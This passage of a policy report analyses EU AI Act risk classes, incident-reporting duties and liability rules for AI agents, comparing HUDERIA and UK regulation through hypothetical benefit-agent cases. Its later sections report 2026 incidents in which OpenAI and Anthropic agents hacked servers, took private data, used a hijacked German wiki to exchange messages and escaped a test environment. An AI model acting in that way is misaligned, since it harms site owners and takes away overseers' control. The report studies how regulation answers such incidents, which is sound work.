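This answers whether the Act applies, but not whether its requirements work. Nannini and colleagues themselves conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. The Act is therefore strict as written, but it may leave a supplier with no legal way to sell such an agent, or tempt the supplier to claim that the agent's behaviour is stable. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and has invited bids for research into how to evaluate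 their safety.

The draft on linked actions shows that the Commission can fix some problems by interpreting existing law. Guidelines may explain what counts as one system, but they can't add price-setting to Annex III or give the AI Office more engineers.

### HUDERIA's four questions

HUDERIA, a method that the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted in 2024, comes closer to what Novelli and colleagues want. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Its method helps governments and companies assess how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Users study the context, consult the people affected, assess the risks and plan how to reduce them, and they repeat these steps as circumstances change.

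To compare risks, they consider how grave the harm would be (scale), how many people it would affect (scope), how far anyone could undo it (reversibility) and how likely it is (probability). Two errors by the housing-benefit agent show why these questions are useful:

| | Counts holiday pay as income | Sends a letter to a violent partner's home |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Moderate: €60 a month | Possibly fatal |
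| Scope | Every applicant with holiday pay | One household |
| Reversibility | Mostly, through back payments | None once he has read it |
| Probability | Almost certain in such cases | Low |

The AI Act puts both errors in the same risk class because the same agent makes them. HUDERIA separates them, and their remedies differ too. The town could correct the first with better instructions and back payments, but it would have to prevent the second by having a person approve any letter to an applicant who has asked for a safe address.

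HUDERIA is voluntary. It does not combine the four answers into a score, so two careful teams could rank the errors differently. It would also miss the risk from the violent partner if nobody thought of it. A town could use it alongside the AI Act to decide which parts of a high-risk system need the most attention.

### The UK's sector regulators

The UK has no general AI law and no official list of high-risk systems. Existing regulators apply the laws of their own fields, guided by five principles that the government published in 2023: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision.

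If a British town used the office agent, the agent would not have a risk class that changed as it moved between departments. Data protection and equality law would cover both its choice of job applicants and its decisions on benefits, and the law on benefits and appeals would also apply to the benefit decisions. If a bank or a hospital used the agent, a finance or medicines regulator might be responsible.

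A regulator that knows its field may notice a danger that a general list omits. For example, the Competition and Markets Authority can study agents that raise prices together, a risk Annex III does not mention. But it can be unclear which regulator is responsible when one agent handles a person's shopping, bank account and medical appointments. Britain also has no equivalent of the high-risk rules that would require a supplier to assess every benefits or recruitment agent before selling it.

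The EU's risk classes still matter to British suppliers, however, because the AI Act covers companies outside the EU if they sell an AI system there or if people in the EU use its output. A Manchester firm that sells a CV-sorting agent to an employer in Dublin will have to meet the high-risk rules for that sale, even if it can sell the same agent to an employer in Leeds without meeting them.

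## How incidents are defined, reported and answered for

An agent's risk class determines what its supplier must do before selling it. If the agent then causes harm, other definitions determine who must report the harm, and liability law determines whether the people affected can claim compensation.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

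- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption to the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

According to the law firm Hunton, the Commission's draft guidance treats misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions, even if the system does not break down.

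The wording can still leave out events most people would call serious. Read literally, "irreversible" excludes a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, because operators restored almost all the power by the next morning. If an AI system had caused it, the blackout would count only if it also led to another listed outcome, such as a death.

The OECD published a finer scale in 2024. A hazard could plausibly lead to harm, an incident does, and a serious incident leads to grave harm such as a death. A disaster disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope using its own resources.

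If a town's tests show that its benefit agent loses applicants' requests that letters go only to a safe address, that is a hazard. If a letter then reaches an applicant's violent partner and the applicant has to move again, that is an incident, and if the partner seriously injures the applicant, it is a serious incident. A disaster would be much larger, such as an agent stopping benefits across a whole country until food banks and shelters could no longer cope.

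The European Commission wants its approach to fit with the OECD's work on incidents. But the AI Act's reporting duty roughly matches only the top two levels of the OECD's scale, so a hazard that a town finds before it causes harm would not appear in any serious-incident report.

### Who reports, and how quickly

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. This is normally the authority in the country where the incident happened. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

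Article 55 sets no number of days, but the Code of Practice does for the companies that signed it. These are the latest dates for a first report:

| Outcome | High-risk system (Article 73) | Model with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
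| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other listed harm | 15 days | 15 days |

Under Article 73, the deadline for reporting an incident is counted from when the provider becomes aware of it. The provider must report sooner if it establishes that its system caused, or probably caused, the incident. A provider that is still investigating can send an incomplete report first. The two-day limit also applies to breaches that harm people across several member states.

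*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* (act legal) says the Commission expects model providers to collect relevant information before a serious incident occurs, because it is easily lost or overwritten. The Code also covers near misses. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the Act never uses this term. Signatories must consider near misses when identifying risks and may have to reassess their safety frameworks because of them, but they do not have to report each one.

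### Why Article 73 has little effect yet

The 2026 omnibus appears to have left Article 73's starting date, 2 August 2026, unchanged. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The supplier of a benefit agent therefore has a good argument that it has nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027.

For towns that buy their agents before then, the gap could last until August 2030. Article 55 is already in force, so EU law currently requires incident reports about the most powerful models but hardly any about the systems that decide people's benefits.

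### An agent that stops benefits for 5,000 households

In this hypothetical case, a city buys a housing-benefit agent in 2028, after the high-risk rules have started to apply. After an update, the agent fails to read renewal forms that arrive as scanned images. It records that 5,000 households sent no form and stops their payments. In the first month, the households lose an average of €250 each, or €1.25 million in total.

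Under Article 26, the city must immediately inform the supplier and then the market surveillance authority. The supplier must send a report under Article 73 within 15 days of learning of the incident. If the city had given this task to a general office agent against the supplier's clear instructions, the city might count as the provider and have to send that report itself.

It is less clear which legal ground applies. Nobody has died, a city benefits office is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, and unpaid money may not count as harm to property. The remaining ground is fundamental rights, but housing benefit is mainly a matter of national law, and a breach of national rules alone would not meet the definition.

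Data protection law is probably the best ground. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the city now holds a false record that 5,000 people failed to send a form. If no caseworker considered the cases, the city may also have broken the rules on solely automated decisions. Equality law could provide another ground if most of the people whose payments the agent stopped were of one ethnic origin. If a tenant became seriously ill after losing her home, the incident could also qualify as indirect harm to health.

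The definition sets no minimum number of people. An error affecting one household could meet the definition if the agent breached that household's rights, while an error affecting 5,000 might not without such a breach. A supplier that looked only at the size of an error could wrongly include or exclude it.

After receiving the report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include restricting the agent's use. It must also inform the Commission and the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. The supplier must investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the agent in any way that could hide the cause. In the meantime, the city can restart the payments by hand if it still has enough staff who know how to do it.

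The city may also have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours if the agent deleted the forms because of a security failure, but a wrong decision is not automatically a data breach. The company that built the underlying model might have to inform the AI Office if the model carries systemic risk, but it may never learn that its model was involved.

None of these reports restores a household's stopped benefit. The household still has to complain or appeal, unless the city corrects the error itself.

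### Harm without one faulty system or one event

Suppose the same 5,000 households were spread across 200 towns, with 25 in each. A single supplier of all the agents might notice the pattern, but if each town built its own agent on a shared model, none of the 200 providers could see it. Even if every provider reported, reports from towns in different countries would go to different authorities.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes one system, one occurrence and a simple chain of causes. The paper uses Germany's petrol stations as an example of harm that arises from interaction between pricing programs. But these programs are not normally classed as high-risk, so better guidance on Article 73 alone would not bring them into the reporting system.

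The phrase "directly or indirectly" lets the Act cover some harms that pass through several systems. If a town's agent sends a wrong income figure to a housing association, which passes it to a bank, the town's agent has indirectly led to the refused loan. The phrase works less well when no system made the first mistake. The OECD's definition fits these cases better because it covers a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems", while the AI Act refers to the malfunction of "an AI system".

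Slow harm is also hard to report as an incident. When a benefits office loses its last experienced caseworker, for example, nothing has malfunctioned and the 15-day reporting period has no start date.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to cover cumulative harm and to give researchers, civil society and whistleblowers a clear way to report it. The Act already lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach. But a tenant in one town has no way to know that people in 199 other towns received the same wrong letter. An outside researcher who could compare their cases might discover the shared error.

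### The first test of the rules

The first serious test of incident reporting came in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about hacking by their models before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) reports. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

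In August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. By 1 September it had confirmed sending them to more than 30 AI providers, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. It asked providers of the most advanced models about the security of their test environments, the use of outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release.

The next incident involved DSEwiki, the German website that OpenAI's agents had used to exchange messages. On 7 September, three days after the researchers published their findings, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that he would not say when OpenAI sent it, even though timing is central to a duty to report without undue delay.

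Press reports disagree about which incident that report covered. TNW and Swissinfo took it to be about the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September and apparently based on the same press briefing, says that OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face but not the wiki. Regnier did not name the incident in his quoted remarks. He was answering questions about the wiki, which supports TNW and Swissinfo's reading but does not prove it.

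If OpenAI did report the wiki incident, it may not have been required to. Hennis finds that none of the four outcomes clearly fits, since nobody was hurt and the damage to a nearly unused website was small. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to report a doubtful case.

Lawyers and analysts also disagree about the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents took over servers and obtained private data. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, are less sure, because it arguably caused none of the four outcomes. The Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but this guidance isn't binding.

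OpenAI did not formally report a third episode. Independent researchers said that its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the alleged attempt. A failed attempt that causes no harm is not a serious incident under a narrow reading of the definition.

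OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further, more specific questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

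Days later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that she still had no complete picture. She said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

Several outlets call these steps an investigation, but Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission usually requests information first and could also open an investigation. By the end of November, the Commission had apparently announced no fine or corrective order against either company. The AI Office has around 125 staff, and an unnamed EU official told AFP that dependence on American technology might make the EU hesitate to use its full powers, The New Indian Express reports.

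### Whether the Act covers models in testing

A company could also avoid these duties by showing that the Act did not apply when its agents escaped. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model before its release. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model it had never released.

A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use.

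However, Article 55 applies to providers, and a company normally becomes a model's provider by putting it on the market. The Act's exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as planned, temporary tests outside a laboratory, which doesn't describe an accidental escape well. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, also say that the current rules do not apply to testing. They see this as a gap that leaves Europeans unprotected, but a company could use the same reading as a defence.

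Much depends on what "affects the EU market" means. An attack on a platform that thousands of European developers use probably affects the market, but thousands of edits to a little-used wiki might not. The argument for exclusion would also be weaker for a model already on sale when it took part in an escape. Only the EU Court of Justice can settle this, and no case had reached it by November 2026.

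Companies would not have to report an escape by an unreleased model under their interpretation of the Act, although such a model carried out much of the worst known attack. Under the Commission's interpretation, they would need to know within days which of their test agents have accessed a European website.

### What public incident databases can show

Reports to the authorities are generally confidential, so outsiders have to rely on public databases. The AI Incident Database collects cases that people submit, usually with press articles, and its editors group the articles by event. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find cases in the news.

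These databases show that a kind of failure has happened, and often how it unfolded, but not how common it is. The number of entries depends on how many harmful errors occur and what share become public, so it can rise even when errors fall. If there are 10,000 errors in one year and 1% become public, a database can record 100. If there are 5,000 the next year but journalists uncover 3% of them, it can record 150.

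Calculating a rate would also require the number of decisions that agents make in Europe, which no official survey counts. A country with many entries may simply have more agents, more journalists or more news in English.

Deciding which incidents count as European is also difficult. Researchers could classify the DSEwiki episode as European based on where the harm occurred, or as American based on who ran the agents.

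Benefit errors are probably among the hardest cases to find, because journalists rarely see the letters. Mandatory reports could fill some of this gap, but few jurisdictions require them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) states that only the EU and China had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. The EU's experience since then suggests that a mandate still doesn't give regulators a full count.

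### Who pays for the harm

A fine under the AI Act goes to public funds, so people who want compensation have to claim under another law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

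Proving this can still be difficult with an AI agent, so the directive makes it easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage. Delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules therefore delays one way for claimants to prove their case.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover financial loss on its own, or claims by companies. These limits exclude many of the harms that autonomous decisions cause:

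| Harm | Claim under the new directive? | Another possible route |
|---|---|---|
| A misdirected letter leads to a violent attack | Possibly, against the agent's supplier | Claim against the town |
| A household's assistant deletes family photographs | Yes, if a defect caused it | Contract with the seller |
| A coding agent deletes a company's database | No | Contract with the supplier |
| An agent stops 5,000 housing-benefit payments | Not for the missing money | Appeal, arrears, or compensation under the GDPR |
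| Agents in training fill a website with posts | Probably not, if nobody had put them on the market | Claim under national law |

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of the remaining cases because it dealt with claims that a provider or deployer was at fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

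Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament warn of "legislative gaps" as a result. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin similarly says "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible when a model hacks a website after its provider has sold the model. The case against another directive is that national law already allows claims for fault, and that companies would have faced more rules on top of the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive. But national law usually requires the injured person to prove what went wrong, and most of the evidence is in the provider's logs.

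Insurance may not cover some losses caused by AI. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that three insurers, including AIG, want to exclude AI-related liabilities caused by systemic risks. If they do, organisations would have to bear such losses themselves or try to recover them from a supplier.

The UK has kept its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which does not clearly cover software sold without a physical product. A British tenant injured by an agent's mistake may therefore have to prove negligence, while a German tenant could rely on the new directive if the supplier put the agent on the market after 9 December 2026.
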